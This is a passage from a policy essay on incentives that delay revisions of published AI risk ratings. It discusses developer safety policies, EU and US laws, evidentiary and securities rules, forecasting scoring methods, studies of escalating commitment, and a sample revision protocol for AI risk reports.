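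Cotra revised publicly within a day of METR's report, apparently without fear of looking inconsistent. But Cotra, Kokotajlo and METR belong to a small community that admires people who change their minds in public, and most of them publish numbers or dates that others can check. Someone who hates to back down can avoid having to by never giving a date. METR's study of programmers missed the tasks on which AI helped most because people would not submit them. Similarly, a collection of published revisions is likely to miss the people most reluctant to revise, so it probably makes slow updating look rarer than it is.

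## What laws and company policies attach to a changed rating

A developer that raises a rating past a threshold, unlike METR or Kokotajlo, may have to add safeguards, delay a product or submit to outside review. Those consequences come soon and are fairly certain, whereas a developer that leaves the rating alone faces none unless someone finds the error or the model causes harm.

Suppose a developer's staff think there is a 60% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and crossing it would mean a delay costing $30 million. If the duty begins only when the company determines that the model has crossed, staff can postpone the cost by asking for more tests. More testing may be the right decision, but staff have no similar reason to ask for it before leaving a rating unchanged. A change that stays below the threshold doesn't trigger the duty, so this incentive should delay changes mainly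 when a rating is close to the threshold.

Thresholds rightly have consequences, because a rating that changed nothing would not protect anyone. But the company that would face those consequences also decides the rating, which creates a conflict of interest.

### What a higher rating triggers

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold once it had put stronger safeguards in place. If it couldn't do that immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. A higher rating could therefore delay a product.

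Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. The company argued that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections.

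The threshold for automated AI research illustrates how the new system works. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

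Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, their combined effect equals a 9-fold increase in computing power. At double the rate, the increase in one year would be 81-fold.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and pursue ambitious security research. Declaring the threshold met requires nothing extra for the security projects, because Anthropic had already launched them by April.

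Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of its board, asks for one. It must also arrange one if a risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully assess the report's conclusions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, described the bar for such a model as very high. The company must delay its work only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

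It isn't obvious how these duties apply to Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that a day earlier, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. Anthropic had applied the threshold to its overall rate of progress, but outside review is automatic only when a model crosses the threshold and the report on that model is heavily redacted. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

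Anthropic also has extra work to do if it rates the risk from the whole industry as high and justifies continuing partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk. It must analyse its competitors' capabilities, explain the benefits of going ahead and describe its efforts to warn the public. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report. In other cases, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision on both the report and any deployment that depends on it, so they would have to act on the rating they approve.

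Overall, a higher rating probably burdens Anthropic less than it did in 2025. That should make the company more willing to publish one, but it also means readers can count on less action afterwards.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could release a model rated "High" only with safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model rated "Critical" needed those safeguards during development too, and OpenAI's pause of parts of Astra's development fits that requirement. OpenAI also committed to reassessing a model when it changed how people could use it, for example by releasing its weights, or when an update brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Because these triggers concerned changes to a model or its use, they applied less clearly to a new discovery about an unchanged model.

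### When Anthropic must reassess

Anthropic's rules have the same gap. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any of those models.

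Neither circumstance covers new evidence that an already analysed model is more dangerous than Anthropic thought. Anthropic can leave that evidence for its next periodic report. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, and the next one is not due until mid-February 2027. Anthropic could therefore learn something on 16 July, publish the resulting revision about seven months later, and still meet its schedule. It may also include evidence from after the period a report covers, as it apparently did in August.

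In its periodic report, Anthropic must describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from its previous description, and explain what those cases meant for the overall risk. The missing filters on contractors' conversations are arguably such a case, although Mowshowitz thought the company had not been obliged to disclose them.

A developer can also change the threshold instead of the rating. Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research in April and revised it on 8 July, a week before the end of the period covered by the August report. Under the July wording, AI that dramatically speeds up research does not meet the threshold if other factors slow research enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration, whereas such a trend might simply continue.

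The distinction is reasonable, and the company recorded the change in the policy and near the start of the August report. Mowshowitz would still prefer developers to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions. Mowshowitz also expected developers to act on an obvious danger that technically fell short of a threshold. If developers do both, the wording matters less than it appears to.

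### The dispute over Mythos Preview

The April 2026 online essay *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accused the company of missing one of its own deadlines. Anthropic had started using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect. It published its discussion of how the model changed its risk analysis 42 days later, on 7 April.

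The stronger of the essay's two arguments concerned public release. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to publish the discussion when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. On 7 April it announced that more than 40 organisations had received access, and that its launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The essay argued that if giving those organisations access was a public deployment, giving the partners access earlier should have been one too.

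A commenter replied that "public deployment" most naturally means that the general public can use a model, which they could not do here. On that reading, Anthropic published before it had to. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's system card had cited the public-deployment rule to explain why it was publishing the discussion. Anthropic might have copied that passage from an earlier card, or written it when it still planned a general release.

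The second argument concerned internal use, and the author was less sure of it. Anthropic's deadline was 30 days after it determined that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. A determination on 24 February would have meant a deadline around 25 March. But Anthropic had acknowledged that it did not know the model's level of risk when it first deployed it internally, so it may have made the determination later or not at all. It rated the misalignment risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which might or might not count as a significant increase.

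Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the accusation publicly. The essay's author thought that the delay itself mattered little for catastrophic risk, but that a company unable to follow a simple checklist would struggle with harder decisions. The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic delayed the discussion to avoid its consequences.

Anthropic has reworded the rule twice since version 3.0. On 2 April, five days before publishing the discussion, it began comparing internal models with those in earlier risk reports instead of with its public models. In May, after the dispute, it refined its approach to these extra analyses. The current version still doesn't define public deployment or set a deadline for the determination that starts the 30 days. A developer could therefore delay publication by delaying the determination, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the delay from a careful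 investigation.

### Laws that require updates

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a revision when the evidence changes, because it covers new evidence about an old model, which Anthropic's triggers leave out. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risks. These grounds can include a serious incident involving the model or a similar one, a change in how people use the model, and developments that cast doubt on the original tests.

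The Code gives companies a "reasonable" time to finish such an update. It also requires a company to update its reports on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, a schedule that METR's template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), follows. A company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and uses have not changed, if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted one, or if a more capable model is less than a month from release. This last exception lets a developer that frequently releases models replace old assessments without revising them.

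Companies send these reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where that would help manage the risks. A developer that fears looking inconsistent may find it easier to revise its assessment confidentially, but the public may not learn of the change.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

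SB 53 does not clearly require a developer to revise a published rating of an unchanged model. But it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that repeats an old rating it no longer believes could break the law. Statements made in good faith and reasonable at the time are exempt, so a developer can raise a rating without conceding that publishing the lower one was illegal.

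New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days.

| Rule | What prompts an updated assessment | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A significantly more capable or riskier model, or the next periodic report | At public release, 30 days after a determination, or three to six months | None |
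| EU Code and AI Act | Grounds to doubt the reasons for accepting a risk, or the regular schedule | A reasonable time, or every six months for the most capable models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | At or before release | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

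The European fines are for breaking the AI Act, since the Code is voluntary. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million. A 5% chance of that fine would have an expected cost of $30 million, the same as the delay in the earlier example. A single California fine would cost far less than the delay even if it were certain, though a regulator might find several violations.

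SB 53 also lets developers write many of the rules they must follow. A company has to explain in its framework what will make it update the framework and when a modified model needs a new disclosure. Because the company must then comply with what it wrote, its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague commitments, which are harder to breach than precise ones. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a breach of the policy is not automatically a breach of SB 53.

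### Whether a revision can become evidence in court

Someone harmed with the help of an AI model might sue its developer and present a later, higher rating as an admission that the earlier one was careless. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence limits this tactic. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use that measure to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. Without such a rule, companies might hesitate to fix a danger for fear that the fix would be used against them in court.

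The rule on remedial measures protects new safeguards better than new ratings. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of a manufacturer's analysis of a fire, because analysing an accident is not a remedial measure. A revised risk report looks more like that analysis than like a repair.

Suppose a contractor had used one of Anthropic's models to hurt someone in January 2026, while the filters were missing. The victim probably could not use Anthropic's April decision to turn the filters on as proof of negligence. But a court might well admit the August report, in which Anthropic explained the gap and restated its February rating.

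Rule 407 bars evidence only of measures taken after the injury, so if a developer raises a rating in August and the harm occurs in October, the plaintiff can use the August revision to show that the developer knew of the danger. Plaintiffs can also use later measures for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible when the company disputes it. States have their own versions of the rule, and California's does not apply to strict product liability claims, which don't require proof of carelessness, though courts have not settled when an AI model counts as a product.

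Leaving a doubtful rating unchanged also carries legal risk. Plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents, and a memo in which staff doubted a rating would look worse if the company had kept publishing that rating. Litigation risk therefore gives a company more reason to keep doubts out of writing than to ignore a danger its staff have already recorded. Keeping doubts out of writing could still slow revision, because people are less likely to act on doubts they haven't written down.

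### Statements to investors

Anthropic gained another legal reason to keep its statements current when it filed to sell shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company had warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. A statement about risk can now mislead investors into buying shares, as well as mislead people deciding whether a model is safe.

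US courts distinguish a duty to correct from a duty to update, much as one might distinguish a correction from a revision. Under the duty to correct, a company that discovers an important statement was false when made must correct it within a reasonable time. The duty to update would apply to a statement that was true at first but became misleading because of later events. Courts disagree about whether this second duty exists. One federal appeals court rejected it in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), while another accepted a narrow version in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (1997).

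If a company discovered that safeguards described in its prospectus had never worked, it would have to correct the statement. If the safeguards had worked until a new attack defeated them, whether the company had to update the statement would depend partly on the court. A company that feared liability or embarrassment might therefore prefer to call a correction a revision.

The rules are stricter for a share offering. A company files a registration statement before selling shares, and it is liable for important false statements or omissions in the version that takes effect. Investors don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them, and the usual protection for forecasts does not cover an initial public offering. The company can amend the statement until it takes effect, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that its contents may change.

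Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph in that document. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and elsewhere in the amended filing it said it might "imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it announced it had met the threshold and removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

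Anthropic may have made these amendments to avoid liability for an outdated prospectus, or because it was still analysing its data and responding to METR's review, published on 5 November. The revision appeared in the document where a false statement could expose Anthropic to the most liability, and someone who followed only its policy page would have missed it.

A risk rating is largely an opinion, which makes it harder to challenge. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false just because it proves wrong, but it can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. If a prospectus described a speed-up as "below two" without mentioning an internal estimate of 1.97 and serious doubt about whether the true figure was below two, a court might have to consider whether the omission misled investors.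 Anthropic's August wording appeared in a risk report before the filing, not in the prospectus.

Shareholders might also complain about a revision that reduces profits. Anthropic is partly protected because its directors, as directors of a public benefit corporation, must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

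### Revising, repeating or disclosing less

A developer that doubts an old rating can revise it, repeat it or disclose less next time. Liability for false statements makes repeating it riskier, but the developer may respond by disclosing less instead of revising the rating. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main US rule against misleading investors, although a half-truth can. A company that has published a detailed assessment therefore has more to correct than one that has published almost nothing.

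Vague statements are also difficult to prove false. If a developer publishes a 1% chance of some harm when its own staff estimate 10%, a court can compare the figures, whereas "very low" could describe either one. A developer could reduce its legal risk by publishing fewer numbers, but readers would then find it harder to tell when a judgment was out of date.

Minimum disclosure rules help to counter this. Anthropic would break its own policy if it went years without publishing an assessment, and SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments when they release new models. These rules do more to make companies publish on time than to make them revise their conclusions.

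On balance, a developer that knows a published statement was false has more legal reason to correct it than to hide the error. The incentives are worse when staff only suspect that a rating is too low, because they can leave the doubt out of the record, delay making a determination or choose vaguer wording, and it would be hard to prove any of these improper.

These rules create incentives in principle, but regulators have had little time to enforce them. California's law has been in force for less than a year, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and New York's law does not yet apply.

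Company policies have a longer record than laws, but companies mostly enforce their own. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its ratings were right. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days past its three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The longer interval may have improved the assessments, but it also let each one stand longer before the company had to repeat the tests.

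## Procedures that could reward timely revision

Most rules now in force don't penalize a developer for changing a rating late. A revision protocol could change that. It sets in advance who reviews a published judgment, when they review it and how they revise it. Researchers have proposed or tested several possible parts of such a protocol, though some that weaken one cause of slow updating can strengthen another.

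### Scoring every day of a forecast

The squared-error rule in Christiano's recession example is called the Brier score. Tournament organisers can average it over every day a question is open, treating each forecast as current until its author replaces it.

Suppose a question is open for 100 days. A forecaster starts at 80%, and evidence on day 20 justifies 30%. If the event doesn't happen, each day at 80% scores 0.64 and each day at 30% scores 0.09, where lower scores are better.

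| | Event doesn't happen | Event happens | Average, if 30% was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to 30% on day 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Waits until day 80 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.41 |

The slow forecaster is lucky three times in ten, so a single question proves little. Over many questions, the prompt forecaster should score better.

A forecaster's average daily penalty is the square of the gap between the published probability and the justified one. If the justified probability is 30%, publishing 80% incurs a penalty of 0.25 a day, and moving only to 70% reduces it to 0.16. A gap of five points incurs just 0.0025. The rule therefore penalises forecasters who refuse to update far more heavily than those who lag slightly behind.

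The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Judging forecasters by it makes their reputations depend on accuracy instead of consistency. Newswise reported that Salvatore Nunnari, a co-author of the experiment with coloured balls, similarly thought evaluators should judge experts on how accurate they prove to be. But a good score does little to offset the loss to a developer that would have to delay a product after raising a rating.

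When a question closes as soon as the event happens, averaging scores over only the days it was open can reward forecasters for overstating the event's probability. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening just after the first day of a 100-day question, and otherwise cannot happen. The first day's forecast makes up the whole score if the event happens but only a hundredth of it if it doesn't, so the forecaster does best by announcing 92% on the first day. Organisers can remove this incentive by always dividing by 100 and giving a perfect score for the days after the event. Questions about whether an AI incident will happen by a certain date need this fix.

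Forecasters could also game the score by answering only easy questions, so someone else should choose the questions. Atanasov and colleagues found that frequent updaters did best in a tournament that scored every day's forecast, but they did not test whether people would have updated less under another scoring rule.

### Paying for each improvement

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the market scoring rule in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003). Under this rule, anyone can change a single public probability. Once the outcome is known, each person who changed the probability receives a payment based on how much their change improved its score, or pays if the change made the score worse.

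Under squared-error scoring, someone who moves the forecast from 80% to 30% gains 0.55 if the event doesn't happen and loses 0.45 if it does. If 30% is the correct probability, the average gain is 0.25. If Bob instead moves the forecast only to 70% and Alice then moves it to 30%, Bob earns 0.15 and Alice earns the remaining 0.40 when the event doesn't happen. The sponsor still pays 0.55 in total, however many people take part, because each person is scored against the previous forecast.

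A trader in a prediction market has reason to report a full change of mind at once if a rival might act first. A developer with confidential evidence has no such rival, so it could wait until the last day and still collect the full payment. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen et al., 2010) shows that traders can also profit in some cases by misleading others first and correcting the price later. A market on AI risk would work best for questions on which several groups have good evidence and none can control the outcome.

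### When the outcome never comes

Questions about catastrophic risk rarely resolve, so neither method can score them directly. A partial solution is to score nearer-term questions, such as whether a developer will report another unauthorised intrusion within six months. These scores can show whether an assessor responds promptly to evidence. They are weaker evidence of the assessor's judgment of distant risks, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship in its tournament between accuracy on near-term questions and forecasts of long-term risk. A developer could also choose questions that are easy to answer but have little to do with the rating.

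Another approach is to ask assessors to predict a later panel's judgment. Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested a version of this in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), rewarding forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. On questions whose answers could be checked, the method did about as well as rewarding accuracy directly.

If assessors are scored on how well they predict a later panel's rating, a panel that updates too little will reward forecasts that also move too little. Suppose the evidence justifies raising a risk from 2% to 10%, but the panel usually makes only half the justified change. An assessor who knows this will do best by predicting 6%. The panel should therefore include people who had no part in the original rating, and it should meet late enough to have better evidence. It would also need access to the developer's confidential data, or assessors would have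 to predict the opinion of people who know less than they do.

### Asking for one report or several

One of Christiano's three proposed remedies for slow updating is for audiences to judge a forecaster's whole record instead of treating changes of belief as direct evidence about the forecaster. Daily scoring does roughly this. Reputations would then depend more on luck. The remedy also works only if everyone cooperates. Even if a tournament adopts the rule, a journalist can still print the old and new ratings side by side.

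Another remedy is for people to predict explicitly how others will change their minds. Christiano doubted that this would work in practice. If such predictions became the main measure of judgment, forecasters might focus on what would persuade others instead of what was true.

The third is social disapproval of people who update too slowly. Christiano worried that it would backfire, because someone criticised for making small changes might make none. Critics would also wrongly accuse some careful forecasters, such as one who is right to wait for a sign before updating.

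An organisation that commissions an assessment can also choose when to ask for the expert's opinion. Li (2005), in *Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols*, used the example of the company owner and the consultant to compare asking for a report after each signal with asking for a single report at the end. A single report removes the temptation to look consistent, so the consultant honestly reports the second, better signal. But the owner never hears about the first signal and loses whatever information it would have added.

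The consultants in the earlier numerical example, half of them smart and half mediocre, show what is at stake.

| What the owner hears | Chance that the project is good |
|---|---|
| One final report of "good" | 80% |
| "Good" twice, everyone honest | 84% |
| "Bad" then "good", everyone honest | 74% |
| "Good" twice, mediocre consultants repeat 36% of the time | 77% |
| "Bad" then "good", mediocre consultants repeat 36% of the time | 75% |

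Two honest reports are more useful than one, especially to an owner who would invest only at 82% or above. But if mediocre consultants repeat their first report in 36% of the cases where their signals disagree, the owner learns more from a single report. In this example, hearing "good" twice is no stronger evidence than hearing it once if mediocre consultants repeat themselves more than about 21% of the time.

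Li concluded that successive reports are better than a single report when all experts report honestly. They can also be better when some experts don't, if the decision needs very precise information and smart experts are not too rare. A single report is better when smart experts are extremely rare, or when mediocre experts' information improves so much faster than smart experts' that everyone would repeat their first report if asked for successive ones.

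Li found that waiting until the end to ask an expert for both signals does not combine the benefits of both methods when smart experts' information improves faster than others'. By then the expert knows the better signal and reports it twice to appear both accurate and consistent. This is a reason for AI developers to record staff estimates on the day they are made. Staff asked in August what they thought in February may recall their estimates as more accurate than they were.

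A single final report is hard to arrange for AI risk because there is no final date and a developer needs a rating before it releases a model. Li also noted that smart experts may volunteer early opinions to show how good they are, which would push everyone else to do the same. A developer could still ask staff to keep their first estimates private until a review is finished. This would protect staff from outside judgment if they changed their estimates, though their managers could still notice the change.

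Adding more reports doesn't always help. In Li's extension to three signals, an expert who repeats a doubtful first report in the second may repeat it again in the third. Knowing that they would then probably be wrong three times can make experts more honest in the second report. But when the last signal improves a great deal for smart experts and not for mediocre ones, mediocre experts may distort their early reports more, because they can still change their minds later without looking bad.

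### Instructions that might reduce escalation

Scoring and reporting rules mainly address reputation. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) tested six techniques for making people less committed to their own decisions. Participants made an investment, learned that it was going badly and then decided how much more to spend. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, describes the six techniques.

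| Technique | What participants did or were told | Effect on further investment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum targets | Wrote down results that, if missed, would lead to a change of policy | Reduced it |
| Less threat | Received instructions that eased worries about justifying themselves | Reduced it |
| Judgment of the process | Expected an evaluation of how they made the decision | Reduced it |
| Judgment of the outcome | Expected an evaluation of how well the first investment did | Tended to increase it |
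| Thorough analysis | Outlined the advantages and disadvantages of each option | Not among the effective techniques |
| Test of ability | Learned that their decisions were a reliable sign of their ability | Not among the effective techniques |

The result for judging outcomes appears to conflict with Nunnari's advice. This may be because participants expected to be judged on their first investment, which they could no longer change. Under daily scoring, a forecaster can improve the rest of the score by changing the forecast. An organisation that wants prompt revisions should therefore not judge assessors on their first rating alone.

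The findings on accountability may not be reliable. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), and records it as failed. They followed the original materials closely in one experiment, then used a stronger manipulation and more participants in another. Neither kind of accountability had any effect. They did not test minimum targets or reduced threat, so the evidence for those two results still comes from the original study.

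Minimum targets are the closest parallel to the thresholds in a developer's safety policy. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding and colleagues tested a similar idea with senior executives who had to decide whether to drop a failing new product. Stopping rules that the executives wrote for themselves did not greatly reduce their commitment to the product, and neither did better information. A rule set for them before the launch worked much better, as did bringing in a new person to make the decision.

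The executives' results suggest that it matters who writes the rule. AI developers write their own thresholds and can reword them, so these are more like the rules that failed. An outside body could set the thresholds instead, but it might choose bad ones because it knows less about the models. Pala and colleagues also pointed out that a fixed stopping rule can prevent people from working out why something is failing.

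Pala and colleagues thought that people might use information better if they were shown what to look for. Business students supported a strategy for a supermarket chain and then learned that it was doing badly. Those given no help put another €624,000 into it on average, out of a possible €1 million. Those given a list of important factors put in €489,000, and those given a diagram of how the factors affected one another put in €433,000. The difference between the list and the diagram could easily have been due to chance, and even the list's effect on spending was uncertain. Giving assessors a short list of things to check is easy enough to try, but this is weak evidence that it would make them revise sooner.

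### What banks learned from changing the decision maker

In 1989, Dunegan and two colleagues tested, inside a working organisation, two standard recommendations for limiting escalation. They found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and for later ones, but none for reducing the risk of project failure.

A much stronger test comes from a multinational bank in Argentina. Its loan officers rated each business borrower's risk every month from 1 (lowest) to 5, and the bank recommended moving a borrower to a new officer after three years. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, compared these ratings with other banks' ratings of the same borrowers.

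During the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic and less useful for predicting default. After accounting for other banks' ratings, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1 by the end of the second year. Near the end of the third year, when officers expected a successor to take over, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1.

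This is convincing because the date of a planned move depended on when an officer had started working with a borrower, not on trouble with the loan. The executive departures that Staw and colleagues studied, by contrast, may have been responses to such trouble. A computer rating that left no room for the officer's opinion showed no similar pattern. The officers' ratings also improved when the planned move did not take place in the third year, which suggests that expecting a successor was enough to improve them.

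Hertzberg and colleagues also found a career motive. An officer who downgraded a borrower in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms. If a successor exposed the bad news instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. Successors' own careers did not suffer for downgrades they made in their first six months. Successors did not seem to exaggerate bad news, since their ratings predicted default as well as those of the officers they replaced.

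Receiving more honest bad news did not make the bank lend less, and its lending grew towards the end of the third year, presumably because it could rely more on the ratings. Similarly, regulators and customers might trust an AI developer's low risk rating more if they have seen the same assessors raise other ratings.

An AI developer could copy this system by giving each risk a new lead assessor on a fixed date. The new assessor would have less personal reputation to protect and no past decision to justify, but would still work for a company that might have to delay a product if the rating rose. The company could also choose a successor who already agreed with the old rating. Rotation also loses expertise, which may be scarce in a small safety team.

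*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied another bank, which responded to risky loans by monitoring them more closely or moving them to a different decision maker. These interventions reduced escalation, as the bank intended. However, they also gave loan officers a reason not to report bad news, and officers were reluctant to give a borrower a worse rating when doing so would trigger an intervention.

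In Argentina, officers changed on a fixed schedule, whereas in this bank a rating triggered the change, and the officers controlled the rating. A developer should therefore schedule outside reviews or changes of assessor at fixed intervals, whatever the current rating. Reserving extra scrutiny for high ratings penalises the people who give them, even though it looks efficient.

### Making revision routine

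Routine procedures try to make a change of judgment an expected event instead of an embarrassing exception. Each has an obvious way around it.

| Procedure | Cause it addresses | How an author could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reports | Reputation, because readers expect some changes | Save bad news for the next report |
| Expiry dates | Commitment, because keeping a rating takes a new decision | Renew it without a real review |
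| Triggers named in advance | Commitment, because authors agree what matters before the news arrives | Choose triggers that are unlikely to occur |
| Public change logs | Reputation, because readers can see the reasons for a change | Bury an important change among trivial ones |

An expiry date can also counter the incentive to avoid new duties. If an expired rating counts as one level higher until someone renews it, the developer gains nothing by delaying. The rule would also pressure reviewers to finish quickly, and developers might respond by publishing vaguer ratings. No developer has tested such a rule on AI risk ratings.

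Medicine offers some evidence on how long a judgment should last. Shojania and colleagues (2007), in *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, checked 100 reviews of medical evidence. Because of new findings, 7% needed updating by the day they were published and 23% within two years. An expiry date should reflect how quickly evidence changes in its field, which for AI probably means months.

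Some medical panels now maintain living guidelines, which let them change one recommendation as soon as important evidence arrives, without rewriting the rest. In November 2020 the World Health Organization advised against giving the antiviral drug remdesivir to hospital patients with COVID-19. In April 2022, after new trial results, it suggested the drug for people with milder illness who were at high risk of needing hospital care. That September it extended the suggestion to patients with severe illness. Each version gave the evidence behind the change.

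This shows that an institution can change its advice repeatedly and in public. It isn't a controlled test of speed, and most evaluations of living guidelines have been about whether teams can keep up with the work. Medical panels also have advantages that AI assessors lack, because they can rely on trials with measurable outcomes and don't sell the drugs they assess. An AI developer could still follow their example by updating one rating at a time, since a change to its weapons rating doesn't have to wait for a new analysis of automated research.

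The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, has tried something similar. Its team published the first full edition in January 2025, followed by two shorter updates that year, one in October on capabilities and their implications for risk and one in November on safeguards. The next full edition came out in February 2026. The updates made new evidence available months earlier than an annual report would have. But the report mainly summarises research and doesn't rate risks on a fixed scale, so it is hard to say whether its authors changed any judgment sooner.

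Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis by US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to state whether a major judgment is new, changed or consistent with earlier published ones. They should also explain how new information or different reasoning led to the judgment, and avoid standard phrases. Requiring a reason for an unchanged judgment removes some of the advantage of not updating, and it helps readers tell whether the judgment was reviewed or neglected.

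The directive makes an exception for recurring products such as daily crisis reports, which need only mention changes. An AI risk report that appears every few months shouldn't have this exception, because silence about whether a judgment has changed is most ambiguous in a series. The directive also assigns probability ranges to words, with "very unlikely" meaning 5% to 20%. Developers could do the same for "very low", but they would need a finer scale, since most catastrophic risks they discuss may fall below 5%.

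Analysts could comply with the rule by writing a plausible explanation that has little to do with their actual reasons. Someone has to judge the quality of the explanation, which is difficult. *Better Together* (Marcoci et al., 2019) found that grading reports reliably against the directive's standards required combining several people's assessments. The study did not test whether the rule makes analysts change their minds sooner.

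The OCC, the US regulator of national banks, expects a bank to investigate when it downgrades a loan to a problem category soon after making it, typically within six months. The bank should determine whether the causes of the downgrade already existed when it made the loan. An AI developer could ask the same question about a changed risk assessment to decide whether it is publishing a revision or a correction, which would make it harder to present an old mistake as new information.

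### A sample protocol for an AI risk report

The following protocol is an illustration that combines these ideas. The numbers are starting points, and nobody has tested the combination.

1. **Rating.** The developer publishes a probability range for each risk, the period it covers and the main evidence for it. Assessors record their own dated estimates before they discuss them.
2. **Expiry.** A rating lasts 120 days. After that, the developer must act as if the risk were one level higher until it completes a review.
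3. **Triggers.** An outside evaluator lists events that require an early review, such as a safeguard failing for more than a week. The developer can add events but can't remove them.
4. **Notice.** Within five working days of discovering such an event, the developer marks the rating "under review". The notice creates no duties except to finish the review within 30 days.
5. **Reviewer.** Someone who neither wrote nor approved the old rating leads every second review. The schedule is the same whether the rating is high or low.
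6. **Explanation.** The reviewer explains why the rating rose, fell or stayed the same, and states whether the cause already existed when the developer published the old one.
7. **Log.** The developer keeps every old version and lists each change, as METR did when it compared its two reviews. If the wording of a threshold changes, the next report gives results under both versions.
8. **Scoring.** An outside body chooses ten questions that will resolve within a year and publishes the assessors' average daily scores.

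Suppose a developer publishes a risk rating of 1% to 3% on 1 February. On 10 March its staff discover that an important filter has been off since December. By 17 March the developer posts a notice that the rating is in doubt. On 9 April a new reviewer raises the rating to between 4% and 8% and labels the change a correction, because the filter was already off when the developer published the first rating. Readers learn of the problem within a week of its discovery, and the developer has a month to work out the size of the error.

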